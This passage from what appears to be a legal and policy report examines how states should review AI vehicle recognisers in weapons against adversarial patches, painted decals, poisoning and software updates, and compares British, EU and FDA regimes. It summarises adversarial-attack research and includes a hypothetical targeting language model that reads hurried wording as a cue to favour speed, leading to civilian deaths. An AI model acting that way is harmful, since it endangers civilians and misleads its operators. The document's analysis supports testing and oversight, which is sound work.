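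When Zheng and colleagues printed a patch and photographed it, two of the defences, NAPGuard and LGS, removed it. Both failed a harder test in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers designed one shirt and pair of trousers to fool several defended detectors, then filmed two people turning around in the outfit. The undefended detector missed the wearer in 96% of images, and the outfit succeeded more than 64% of the time against each of nine defences. Clothes cover much more of a person than the patches in earlier tests, and a defence that works well against the patches its designers expected can fail against a larger pattern. A reviewer who saw only the earlier results would have been too confident in both defences.

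Adaptive tests can also show real improvement. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) trained a car detector with random patches on the cars and, for part of the training, with the backgrounds blacked out. The detector gives each car a confidence score from 0 to 1 and normally reports the car if the score exceeds 0.5. Against attacks designed around each defence, the new defence scored 0.62, while the others scored between 0.14 and 0.30. The most effective of five further variations of the attack reduced the new defence's score to 0.48, just below the reporting threshold. It was still clearly better than the others, but less able to withstand a persistent opponent than the first test had suggested.

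### Several kinds of sensor

Even if two sensors each have a good record, their errors may not be independent, so testers have to try to deceive both at once.

Adding radar does not rule out deception. *SAIPAS* (2025) describes simulated attacks in which physical reflectors misled software that recognises targets in radar images, even when the attacker did not know the radar's viewing angle. The simulations do not show that an opponent could deceive a camera and a radar at the same time, which would probably be much harder. A reviewer could give a system with both sensors credit for that difficulty, but should not simply multiply the sensors' separate error rates.

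### Certified robustness

A failed attack in adversarial testing proves very little. Certified defences address this weakness by mathematically guaranteeing that no change to the input within a stated limit can alter the system's answer, including changes nobody has thought of.

Randomized smoothing is the best-known method for image classifiers. The developer makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and takes the label that the classifier gives most often. The certified radius is

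R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)]

R is the size of the largest change for which the guarantee holds. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every colour value. σ is the standard deviation of the noise. On a noisy copy, the most common label has a probability of at least pA, and every other label has a probability of at most pB. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

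Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, pA is 0.99 and pB is 0.01. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so R is 0.125 × 4.66, or about 0.58. No change to this image smaller than R can alter the smoothed classifier's answer.

The developer has to estimate pA by sampling. The 3/n bound is valid here because the developer's software draws the noise and an opponent cannot choose it. If 300 new noisy copies all receive the expected label, the chance of a different label is below about 1% with 95% confidence, so the developer can use 0.99 for pA. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, which testing more copies can reduce.

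A radius of 0.58 is small compared with the change a painted pattern can make. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a patch of 50 by 50 pixels contains 7,500 colour values. Changing each by 0.5 produces a total change of about 43, more than 70 times the certified radius. The guarantee also does not cover a new camera angle or heavy shadow that changes the image by more than the radius. It does not prevent poisoning either, because a smoothed classifier can reliably repeat an error that someone planted in its training data.

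The certificate guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, not that it is right. If the classifier already mistakes an unpainted van for an armoured carrier, the certificate applies to the wrong label. Smoothing also needs thousands of runs per frame, which Wang and colleagues call impractical for aerial detection. In their test, even a patch of random colours reduced the detector's average confidence from 0.91 to 0.46.

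Other certificates are designed specifically for patches. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes DetectorGuard, which can prove for some objects that no patch will hide them, provided its assumptions about such things as the number and size of the patches hold. It reduces ordinary performance by less than 1%. When Zheng and colleagues tested DetectorGuard and another certified method against a single patch, both methods scored about 69 out of 100 on one detector, compared with 87 for the best uncertified defence and 32 for no defence.

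The certified methods did worse on average than the best alternatives in that test, but their protection does not depend on which attacks the testers tried. For a weapon, the value of that protection depends on whether an opponent has any reason to respect the assumptions behind it. DetectorGuard's guarantee also covers only hidden objects, not a van that the software mistakes for a tank.

### Tests outdoors and from the air

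Printing a pattern and photographing it from the air introduces difficulties that a digital test leaves out, such as faded colours, blur, shadows and changing angles. A few research teams have tried this with cars, and their results differ widely.

Woo and Lee printed patterns for three cars and filmed the cars from a building at about 40 metres and from a drone at about 60 metres. The detector's average confidence fell to between 20% and 75% of its normal level, depending on the car, the light and the arrangement of the pattern. The arrangement that worked best on digital images, where it reduced confidence by 85.5%, was not the best outdoors. A reviewer who relies on digital tests can therefore misjudge which attack is most dangerous, as well as how often attacks succeed.

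Wang and colleagues put printed patches on car roofs beside a street. Confidence fell from 0.83 to 0.01 in the undefended detector, and from 0.92 to 0.75 in the defended one. This is encouraging, but they had designed the patches against the undefended detector, so the outdoor test did not show how well the defence works against an opponent who knows about it. With motion blur, which is common in drone footage, the defended detector's confidence was only 0.65 even without a patch.

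Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, stuck printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles for their main physical test and took 21 usable pairs of photographs, with and without the decal. The decals did not succeed in any of the pairs. The researchers excluded the session's one success because that photograph was taken from closer than the range they were studying.

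With no successes in 21 trials, the upper bound on the attack's success rate is 13.3%. The simulation had predicted 12.1%, so the result is consistent with both an attack that fails and one that works as predicted, as Shrestha and colleagues point out. The 21 pairs also came from only seven poses. If each pose counts as one trial, the upper bound rises to about 35%.

Their simulations give some reason to think that attacks from the ground are harder than digital demonstrations suggest. Against one model, the decal's success rate fell from 69% at heights of 19 to 30 metres to under 4% at 50 to 63 metres. When the researchers designed a separate decal for each image, the attack succeeded on all 24 images, but a single printable decal meant for any vehicle succeeded on only ten, so an opponent who wants one pattern for a whole fleet of vans has a harder task.

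The researchers also tested plain decals of the same size. For the object detectors, between half and nine-tenths of the attack's apparent success came from having any decal on the roof. Without this comparison, a reviewer could mistake the effect of an ordinary advertisement for that of a deliberate attack.

The height result does not hold for every system. Woo and Lee used different software and still measured large drops in confidence at 60 metres, even though their roof prints were smaller than the simulated decal. None of these teams tested a fielded military system. Most of the physical attacks tried to hide a car or a person, but the danger to civilians comes mainly from false positives. Zheng and colleagues did include patches that make a detector report objects that are not there, and the 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle shows that a solid object can cause a false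 positive. But the aerial studies give a reviewer almost no basis for estimating how often a detector would classify a painted van as an armoured carrier, so the state would have to test that itself.

### Standards for robustness testing

Two international standards bodies, ISO and the IEC, publish the ISO/IEC 24029 series on how to assess the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, from 2023, sets a standard for using formal methods, which prove that a network's output stays within certain limits for every input in a defined range. ISO has also been developing a third part on statistical methods.

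The series gives reviewers and suppliers a common vocabulary, and formal methods require a supplier to define the range of inputs that a claim covers. But the series does not set an acceptable error rate for a weapon, and a supplier could follow it correctly and still choose a range that excludes painted vehicles. The proof software can also be faulty. Talluri cites a study that found bugs in three established verification tools, so a reviewer should ask which tool produced a proof and whether anyone has checked the result independently.

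In 2025 NIST, the American standards agency, updated its classification of attacks on AI systems and ways to reduce them. Testers can use it as a checklist of the kinds of interference to consider. RobustBench has become an informal standard for comparing defences, but its attacks are fixed, and Talluri notes that newer attacks can reverse its rankings. Any fixed test has this problem once developers start building systems to pass it.

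A better standard for weapons would specify how testers should search for weaknesses but let them choose the attacks. Directive 3000.09 partly does this by requiring tests against adaptive adversaries.

### What a reviewer could reasonably ask for

No test can guarantee that the vehicle recogniser will resist every pattern. A reviewer can still insist on evidence that makes the remaining danger clear enough to judge. Four items would cover most of what the research supports:

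- A threat model, which is a written description of the opponent that the developer has assumed. It should cover what the opponent knows about the system, what they can alter, and how many attempts they get. For the recogniser, it might assume an enemy who has captured a drone and can paint any vehicle but cannot reach the training data.
- Adversarial testing by people who do not answer to the developer. They need full knowledge of the defences, and should test real objects through the weapon's own camera at the planned height. Their report should count false positives separately and record how much time and access they had.
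- An upper bound on the ordinary error rate, with the number of independent trials and the vehicles, places and weather they covered.
- A list of unresolved weaknesses, including attacks that worked and kinds of interference that nobody tested. Each entry should identify who would be in danger and what other safeguard would protect them.

Suppose the recogniser makes no errors on 3,000 different civilian vehicles in open desert. An independent team then spends six weeks trying to deceive it, and four of the 50 designs they paint on vans make it report an armoured carrier. The first trials support an error rate below 0.1% in that desert when nobody interferes, and the team's tests show that a capable opponent can make the recogniser fail. The reviewer should not average the two results, or conclude from the team's tests that 8% of painted vans are at risk, because an enemy would use only the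 designs that work.

The developer might then retrain the software until it rejects all four designs. The team has to attack the new version from the beginning, because rejecting known designs is much easier than resisting new ones. If six more weeks produce no success, the reviewer has learned that deceiving the system now takes more effort, but cannot calculate an error rate from this result.

A defence ministry could hardly argue that such tests are too slow or expensive to be feasible, since university researchers carried out the outdoor tests with printed paper, a few cars and a drone. It could argue this about tests covering every landscape and every possible enemy, but the reviewer can limit the tests to the places and opponents for which the state wants approval. Secrecy is a better reason to withhold the results than to skip the tests, since testers and reviewers can hold security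 clearances.

The reviewer also needs to check that the other safeguards work when the recogniser is wrong. If the listed safeguard against painted vans is a human operator, testers should show operators painted vans through the drone's camera, together with the software's wrong label, and count how many the operators catch. If the only listed safeguard is the recogniser's confidence score, the reviewer has no good evidence for approving the weapon on a road that civilians use.

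## When a new weakness or an update requires a new review

Even a careful approval covers only one version of the vehicle recogniser, for certain uses, as people understood it on a certain date. Goussac and Liivoja note in their Lieber Institute article that AI needs changes over time to maintain or improve its safety and effectiveness, so acquiring it is more like buying a service than goods.

An approval can go out of date when engineers change the software, when forces start using it for something else, or when someone discovers a fault that was there from the start. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, points out that most rules on repeat reviews require one only after a change, so they don't cover the discovery of an existing fault.

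### Tyres on tanks

In May 2025, lawyers and engineers at a symposium on the future of warfare discussed a case in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks, the other side's autonomous weapons no longer recognise the tanks as military objectives, and engineers have to update the software. Andrew McKee, the senior lawyer for the US Army in Europe and Africa, and Christina Colclough, who teaches at West Point, describe the case in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. They think armies will sometimes need such updates within hours because the enemy will keep changing its methods.

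Covering tanks in tyres makes the software miss them, but Article 57 does not oblige an army to find more tanks. The danger to civilians comes from the update to fix this. Engineers would probably retrain the software on pictures of tyre-covered tanks labelled as tanks. The new version might then mistake any large vehicle with tyres piled on it for a tank, including a lorry delivering them to a dealer.

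Suppose the old version recognised 10% of the disguised tanks and mistook 0.1% of tyre lorries for tanks. The new version recognises 85% of the tanks but mistakes 4% of the lorries. In an area with 20 disguised tanks and 200 tyre lorries, the old version would on average find two tanks, and it would pick out one lorry for every five such areas. The new one would find 17 tanks and pick out eight lorries, so nearly a third of its targets would be civilian. Engineers who tested the update only on tanks would see the higher recognition rate but miss the increase in mistaken lorries.

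According to McKee and Colclough, U.S. Army lawyers must review every weapon before it is fielded. If soldiers later modify the weapon in a way that substantially alters its intended use or anticipated effects, the lawyers' opinion no longer holds, and the National Security Law Division, a headquarters office, must carry out a new review. The Army's *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (2019), the regulation that sets out this procedure, also requires a review for urgent purchases under rapid fielding programmes.

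It is unclear whether the tyre update triggers this rule. The weapon still targets tanks, so its intended use has not changed. Its anticipated effects have changed if the army expects it to hit more lorries, but the army has no reason to expect that until someone tests for it. A unit that skips the test can honestly say it anticipates no change. McKee and Colclough want the Army to decide at what point retraining on new enemy tactics requires a new review.

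### Which changes are material

Buchan treats an existing weapon as "new" under Article 36 when it undergoes a material change. If a state modifies software that defends its own networks so that the software can pursue attackers into their networks, the state must review it again. If engineers make a drone smaller and lighter to save fuel, the state does not need to review it again. The tyre update falls between these examples because the recogniser has the same function, but the weapon may attack different objects.

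Military lawyers already face this problem with cyber weapons, whose code changes often. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano, Lieber Institute, 2025) suggests applying the Tallinn Manual's standard to AI. That standard requires a new review after significant changes, but not after minor ones that leave operational effects unchanged. The paper acknowledges that the boundary is hard to draw in practice.

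In 2011 the U.S. Air Force provided for legal review of any planned modification to a cyber capability. Its 2018 instruction, *The Law of War*, exempted minor modifications, meaning changes that are needed to deploy, use, control or recover the software and "do not change the intended effects". The exemption did not cover weapons.

Intended effects would be a poor test of whether an update to the recogniser needs a new review. Nobody intends it to attack tyre lorries, so an update could cause such attacks without changing its intended effects. The Army's test of anticipated effects is better, provided that somebody is required to look for unwanted effects first. Engineers could run the old and new versions on the same stored pictures of civilian vehicles and compare the mistakes. If the new version makes new errors, the change is material for the people in those vehicles, even if the engineers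 altered very little code. The pictures would have to include tyre lorries, so someone has to consider which civilian objects resemble the enemy's latest disguise.

Australia's plan to review autonomous weapons throughout their service life makes it less important to classify each change. Damian Copeland describes a similar process in the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach*. Lawyers first tell designers what the law requires, then decide before the weapon's first use whether it is lawful, and continue to monitor its legality while forces use it.

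Buchan rejects continuous review, arguing that only a material change makes a weapon new. The text of Article 36 supports this view, since it lists study, development, acquisition and adoption but not service. Australia's approach is still the safer policy for a learned system, because a reviewer who waits for a material change depends on someone else to notice it. A state could combine the two approaches by having engineers monitor the system continuously and having lawyers review it again when its behaviour changes.

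A change of use can require a new review even when the software stays the same. If the reviewers approved the recogniser for open desert and a commander wants to fly it over a border town, the vehicles in the trials are no longer representative of those it will encounter. Britain requires a further review after any change in a system's use or capability. The U.S. Air Force instruction covered uses that earlier reviewers had not reasonably contemplated or authorised. Clear conditions of use make such a change easy to recognise, because it would breach one of them.

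Buchan argues that a state must also review a weapon again when its international obligations change. An approved recogniser could therefore need a new review if the Geneva negotiations produce a binding treaty.

### Who should review an update

McKee and Colclough call the Army's central review a "single point of failure" that cannot keep pace with innovation at the front. They suggest three remedies:

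- Legal advisers in army units could carry out preliminary reviews, for example while a brigade experiments with a weapon. Final approval would come from higher up as the weapon matures, with more delegation during combat operations.
- Headquarters could review the basic system once and let lawyers at the level of a whole theatre of war review later modifications.
- A streamlined board at headquarters could set priorities and fast-track urgent cases, with AI helping to screen the requests.

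Some of this would need little legal innovation. The Army's Judge Advocate General, its most senior lawyer, may already designate other offices to review specific systems. Under the 2018 instruction, lawyers at the U.S. Air Force's major commands could receive authority to review cyber capabilities. They could not delegate it further without permission, and they had to send headquarters a copy of each review. Vestner and Borgesano report that Germany reviews cyber tools while planning an operation and combines the review with the duty to take precautions. Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts thought that advice from a legal adviser at the relevant level of command could replace a formal review.

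The comparison with cyber weapons is limited because programmers usually tailor a cyber tool to a specific operation or target. A lawyer on the planning staff can then ask what the new version will do to that target. The recogniser, however, will be used on vehicles that nobody has listed, so the lawyer needs test results and someone who can explain them. Buchan doubts that commanders in the field and their legal advisers would have such help.

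Theatre-level review of modifications is the most promising of the three proposals, because a theatre headquarters could employ a few engineers and keep its own collection of local vehicle pictures. It should send copies of its reviews to the central office, as the Air Force required. Otherwise, two theatres could approve different fixes, and neither would learn that the other's version attacks tyre lorries. AI screening is riskier. It might give the tyre update low priority because the weapon's function has not changed.

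Delegation shortens the wait for a lawyer, but the lawyer still has to wait for tests. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* quotes Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, as saying the Pentagon "is not well postured yet" to test software that needs continuous updating. The Army is also speeding up the release of equipment to its forces. According to the U.S. Army's *Army Signs Streamlined MRP Aligning Authority with PAEs to Accelerate Capability Delivery*, a six-month pilot that began in autumn 2025 exempted 26 programmes from the existing release policy. Release is separate from legal review, but faster release leaves lawyers less time for their reviews.

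### Faults that were there all along

Kwik imagines autonomous drones that kill several civilians during a month-long operation. A traditional clothing pattern, seen from a certain angle, makes the software misidentify the wearer. The testers had checked regional clothing, but not from that angle. Several platoons report similar incidents, but each commander may treat their own as an isolated accident. Neither the software nor the region has changed since the review, so a rule that requires a new review only after a modification would not require one here.

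Belgium's review procedure is an exception. Under its 2018 text, a weapon goes back for evaluation if relevant new information appears after the review committee has dealt with the weapon. Kwik goes further and proposes that approvals be provisional from the start. The state would collect data after each deployment, whether or not anyone had complained, and could change its legal assessment without delay. For the drones, the state might add a condition barring them from regions where people wear such clothing.

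Revising the formal approval would probably take longer than the operation, so Kwik also wants commanders to check for civilian harm after attacks and share what they find with other units and their superiors. Combined reports from several platoons would reveal a pattern that no single platoon could see. Commanders whose drones had never failed would also have to respond, because their drones run the same software.

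Until engineers find the cause of a failure, precautions should cover the widest plausible explanation. Three of Kwik's hypothetical commanders act reasonably. One stops using the drones, another flies them only after checking that no local civilians are in the area, and a third uses them only for defence where no local civilians are present. A fourth checks only that nobody nearby is wearing distinctive clothes, which is unreasonable because the reports show only that the victims were local civilians. Similarly, a commander whose weapon has attacked a van with a striped roof should not assume that vans without stripes are safe from it.

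Finding the cause of a failure may not be enough to justify returning a system to service. In another of Kwik's examples, a language model that advises on targets treats hurried wording as an instruction to put speed before accuracy, so officers approve attacks on civilians. The army could tell officers to avoid certain words, but the model might also react to angry or enthusiastic wording. Kwik would withdraw the model for extensive testing.

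Kwik presents the full scheme as best practice rather than existing law, and admits that it takes time, money and staff. Armies already have doctrine on learning from past attacks, but Kwik cites research by Hathaway and Khan that found that American assessments were under-resourced and often incomplete. Most assessments are meant to determine whether the attack achieved its military aim. Software that records every input and output would make the work cheaper.

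The duty to respond to a known danger has a firmer legal basis, because Kwik derives it from the duty of constant care and the commander's duty to take precautions. But it gives armies a reason not to look for mistakes, since commanders who never learn of a risk cannot have the guilty mind that a criminal conviction requires. The state should therefore require records and reports instead of leaving them to each unit.

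### When researchers publish a new attack

Suppose a university team publishes a pattern that makes several public vehicle detectors report a van as an armoured carrier. The recogniser's software and use have not changed, so the Army's rule on modifications, the British rule and Buchan's test do not apply. The Belgian procedure applies if the publication is relevant. Directive 3000.09 is harder to interpret, because its clause on new enemy countermeasures concerns variants of an approved weapon, and an unchanged weapon is not obviously a variant just because there is a new way to fool it.

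A newly published attack should prompt a new review if it contradicts something the approval relied on. Reopening the review after every publication would be impractical, because researchers publish many attacks and some of them fail outdoors or against other software. For example, if a drone was approved to fly over a busy road because a test team had failed to deceive its recogniser, a report of a pattern that deceives it may remove the reason for the approval. The same report would matter little if the reviewer had assumed that some pattern would eventually work and had therefore allowed the drone to fly only over empty desert.

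The state can test whether the published pattern works against its drone by painting it on a van and filming the van with the drone's camera. If the pattern works, the approval for the road needs a new review. If it fails, the testers should try variations before ruling out the weakness, because the researchers designed the pattern for other software.

The duty of constant care applies during the review. The state should tell commanders about the publication at once, and they should stop using the recogniser over the road unless a person can identify each target from a clear picture. They could continue using it in the desert.

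### Weapons that keep learning in the field

Engineers could also let the recogniser adjust itself during operations, as a spam filter does when spammers change their methods. It might then learn to recognise tyre-covered tanks without an update. But its first mission might already change it from the version the reviewers approved. Kwik thinks people often overstate this problem, since changing individual numbers inside a network does not fundamentally alter its behaviour. Kwik agrees, however, that it is unclear when gradual changes should trigger a review.

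The simplest safeguard is to freeze the software before fielding, so that only engineers can change it. Some lawyers would allow learning within limits if each review covered the system's present behaviour and anything it might reasonably learn before the next review. A gun could learn to aim ahead of a moving vehicle, because this makes it better at the same task, but not to fire with civilians closer to the target than the review had assumed, even if it destroyed more tanks that way. Boothby would accept a weapon that learns to recognise civilians more reliably, but not one that learns to loosen limits that are based on targeting law.

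These limits would be hard to enforce for the recogniser, because learning to find more tanks may also make it mistake more lorries for tanks. If 50 drones learned separately, reviewers would have to examine 50 different versions. The opponent also controls much of what the drones see and could use this to teach them mistakes, a form of poisoning. A state that cannot guarantee the robustness of a frozen recogniser has little basis for letting one retrain itself near civilians. The drones could still send their recordings to engineers, who would train and test a single new version.

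### Slow reviews and hasty ones

Ukraine is the main example in the argument for speed. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, mentions reports that drones there use basic autonomy for guidance. McKee and Colclough describe a persistent cycle in which each side responds rapidly to the other's innovations. They do not measure the cycle. They say armies need updates within hours to stay effective, but a reviewer cannot treat that as a deadline based on Ukrainian experience.

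The Federation of American Scientists (2016) reported that an updated regulation required the US Army to be able to reprogram its software rapidly as threats changed, with specialists elsewhere supporting soldiers in the field.

The harm from delay depends on the weakness. While lawyers review the tyre update, the army misses tanks and may lose soldiers, but the old software is no more dangerous to civilians than before. Civilians might still suffer indirectly if the army turned to less accurate artillery. While lawyers review a fix for painted vans, civilians are in danger only where the army keeps flying the recogniser near them, and the duty of constant care already requires it to restrict those flights. Neither case justifies skipping the tests on civilian vehicles, and a hasty approval can spread a new fault to every drone at once.

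Headquarters could save time by deciding in advance which updates the theatre's lawyers may approve, as some medical software regulators do when they approve planned changes beforehand. It might allow retraining on newly disguised military vehicles if the new version makes no more errors than the old one on a large set of civilian pictures that the engineers have not seen. The theatre's staff would add pictures of civilian vehicles that resemble the new disguise to this set. The update would go first to a few drones in an empty area, with the old version ready to restore.

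The tyre update in the example would fail this check because it picks out too many lorries. The engineers could add pictures of tyre lorries labelled as civilian, retrain the software and submit it again. In the meantime, the army could use other means to find the tanks.

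## How civil regulators treat weaknesses that cannot be removed

The company that makes the vehicle recogniser could sell similar software to a quarry, a border police force, a hospital or an aircraft manufacturer, but it could not guarantee to any of them that the software was robust. Civil regulators therefore also have to decide whether people may use a learned system with a known weakness, although they can more often assume that nobody is trying to make the system kill someone.

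### "Reasonably practicable" in British safety law

Britain's main workplace safety statute, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, requires employers to protect people from the dangers of their work "so far as is reasonably practicable". Courts still rely on an older mining case to interpret the phrase. Part of an underground road had collapsed and killed a miner named Edwards, and his widow sued the National Coal Board, which ran the mine.

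According to CASCAIDr's summary of *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), mine owners had an absolute duty to make the roof and sides of mine roads secure. Owners who breached this duty were liable unless they proved that preventing the breach was not reasonably practicable. Lord Justice Asquith explained that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". As *Edwards v National Coal Board* records, the owner is excused if there is "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. The owner must make this assessment before any accident. The Court of Appeal decided in favour of the claimant, a widow.

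Wolf's test for attacks requires a precaution when the harm it is expected to prevent is greater than the burden of taking it, measured in the same units. *Edwards* requires the precaution unless the burden is greater than that harm multiplied by a factor well above 1. Courts have not fixed a value for this factor.

Suppose a quarry runs driverless lorries that stop when their cameras detect a person. Engineers discover that one kind of striped jacket hides the wearer from the software, and they expect other patterns to do the same. Radio tags would stop any lorry near a worker, whatever the worker is wearing, but they would cost £200,000 and prevent expected harm worth £100,000. A simple cost-benefit test would not require the tags. Under *Edwards*, the quarry would have to buy them unless it could persuade a court that spending twice the value of the harm prevented is grossly disproportionate,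 which would be difficult when lives are at stake.

The quarry may still have a defence if a hidden weakness is very rare. In *Marshall v Gotham Co. Ld* (1954), reported by ICLR, a mine roof fell because of slickenside, a smooth surface within the rock. The mine's staff had tested the roof by tapping it but had not propped it up. The House of Lords decided for the company because the danger was very rare, and props would have been a considerable burden and given far from complete protection. This reasoning suits a jacket pattern that workers might wear by chance. It would be a poor defence for the military recogniser, because an opponent deliberately looks for the place where a failure would do most harm.

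The burden of proof is the other big difference from feasible precautions. In a British civil claim, the employer has to justify leaving out a precaution, and section 40 of the 1974 Act puts the same burden on an employer in a criminal trial. Article 57 does not assign a burden of proof, but in a war crimes trial the prosecutor has to prove the breach, and the army often holds the evidence. If NATO had had the same burden as the Coal Board, its general answers to the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor would have counted against it. Reversing the burden in a war crimes trial would weaken the presumption of innocence, but a defence ministry could still place the burden on the developer during a weapons review.

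Most employers do not need a regulator's approval before they start using a machine, and their duty continues for as long as they use it. Once the quarry learns about the striped jacket, it has to repeat the calculation with the new risk included, even if the lorries and their software have not changed.

### Acceptable residual risk in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its main safety requirements on high-risk systems. These include AI for listed uses, such as some biometric identification and border control, and AI safety components in products such as lifts and medical devices. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must write technical documentation to demonstrate compliance. For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own system, and national authorities can check the documents. Some biometric systems and many products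 need an assessment by a notified body, an inspection organisation that a member state has designated.

Article 9, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must then eliminate or reduce them through design "in as far as technically feasible", control those it cannot eliminate, and give users the information and, where appropriate, the training they need. The residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable".

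The article does not set an acceptable level of risk, and the provider makes the first judgement. According to VDE, the German electrical engineering association, the standard EN 18228 ranks safe design above protective measures, and both above warnings and training. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the provider may not put the system on the market. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* connects this approach with the British practice of keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable. However, the phrase "technically feasible" does not mention cost, so on paper the duty to improve the design is stricter than the one in *Edwards*.

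Paragraph 3 of Article 9 limits the article to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design or development, or through adequate technical information. A weakness that cannot be removed should usually still fall within the article, although a provider might argue otherwise, because the provider can mitigate the risk by warning users or adding a second sensor. The article also requires controls for "risks that cannot be eliminated", which would make little sense if it excluded such risks.

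Article 9 also requires testing against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined in advance. This stops a provider from choosing the pass mark after seeing the results. But a threshold for average errors does not cover deliberate attacks, so the provider would need a separate one for those.

Article 15 of the European Commission's text addresses attacks on AI systems more explicitly than any of the law on weapons does. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults. They must also resist attempts by unauthorised people to change their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. The provider's technical measures must address poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components and adversarial inputs "where appropriate".

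In the EU AI Act, the phrase "as resilient as possible" appears only in the paragraph on errors and faults. Read literally, the paragraph on attacks would therefore require complete resilience, which no current image classifier could achieve. However, the words "where appropriate" and a sentence tying security measures to the circumstances and risks support a less strict reading. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies gaps in these provisions. Harmonised standards may eventually fill some of them.

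A high-risk system also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements. The provider still has to show separately that the system is accurate and robust.

None of this applies to the army's recogniser. Article 2(3), as quoted by Verfassungsblog, excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Recital 24, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls public international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. The exclusion depends on how a system is used rather than how it is designed. If a border police force bought a version that detects people in drone images, the Act could cover that version but not the army's. An army could also use a certified civilian product outside the Act.

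Articles 9 and 15 do not yet bind anyone. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, but no amendment became law that year. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 as the first formal set of amendments. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the reason, which is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates are now:

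| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A provider that has sold even one unit before the relevant date may keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This gives the provider a reason not to fix a known weakness, because a thorough repair could end the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities, which would include the border police's drone, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

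The 2026 regulation also improves disclosure between companies. When a second company turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must generally disclose the system's "known limitations and failure modes" and give access for testing. The provider can avoid these duties by stating clearly that nobody should convert its system to a high-risk use.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime and to check that it still complies with the Act. A weakness that the provider accepted at launch can therefore become unacceptable later. The duty excludes police forces' sensitive operational data, so the maker of a border police drone might never see some of the drone's errors.

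### Changes that American regulators approve in advance

In the United States, the maker of software that reads medical scans usually has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. For the riskiest devices, the maker must provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. For many others, the maker instead shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

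A learned system may need retraining soon after it is authorised, and a new application for every version would be slow. The FDA therefore lets a maker submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. The maker may then make the changes the FDA has already authorised (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024). The plan includes the planned modifications, the method for developing and validating them, and an assessment of their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*).

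Suppose a company sells software that flags suspected strokes in brain scans and wants to retrain it for a new make of scanner. Its FDA-approved plan might require the new version to find at least 95% of strokes in 2,000 scans not used in training, with no more false alarms than before. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another application. If it finds more strokes but raises too many false alarms, the company has to keep the old version or return to the FDA. Because the FDA approved the test before anyone knew the result, commercial pressure to release an update cannot lower the standard.

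Even with a plan, some modifications still need a new submission, and the guidance sets out when (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Extending the stroke software to tumours would be an obvious example. The current version of the guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Knobbe Martens, an American law firm, quotes the FDA as saying that guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities", so a maker may propose a different way of meeting the law.

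Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022, sets binding security requirements for medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. The maker must give the FDA a plan for finding and addressing vulnerabilities after the sale, including a procedure for outside researchers to report them. It must also list the device's software components and have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure. It must issue regular updates for known unacceptable vulnerabilities, and update as soon as possible when a critical one could cause uncontrolled risks.

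The terms "unacceptable" and "uncontrolled" allow for a weakness that nobody can remove. Under the FDA's 2016 guidance, a vulnerability is controlled when the remaining risk of harm to patients is acceptably low, taking other safeguards into account. For example, a hospital that cannot repair an old infusion pump might disconnect it from the network. If no safeguard is good enough, the risk is uncontrolled and the maker has to act.

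Adversarial inputs are easier to control in a hospital than on a battlefield. To fool the stroke software, an attacker usually has to alter the scan after the machine takes it, and the hospital can prevent this by protecting the connection and attaching a digital signature to each file. The classifier is still as easy to fool, but the attacker can no longer reach its input. A drone cannot be protected this way, because the opponent owns the vans it photographs and a digital signature cannot show whether they were painted to fool the classifier.

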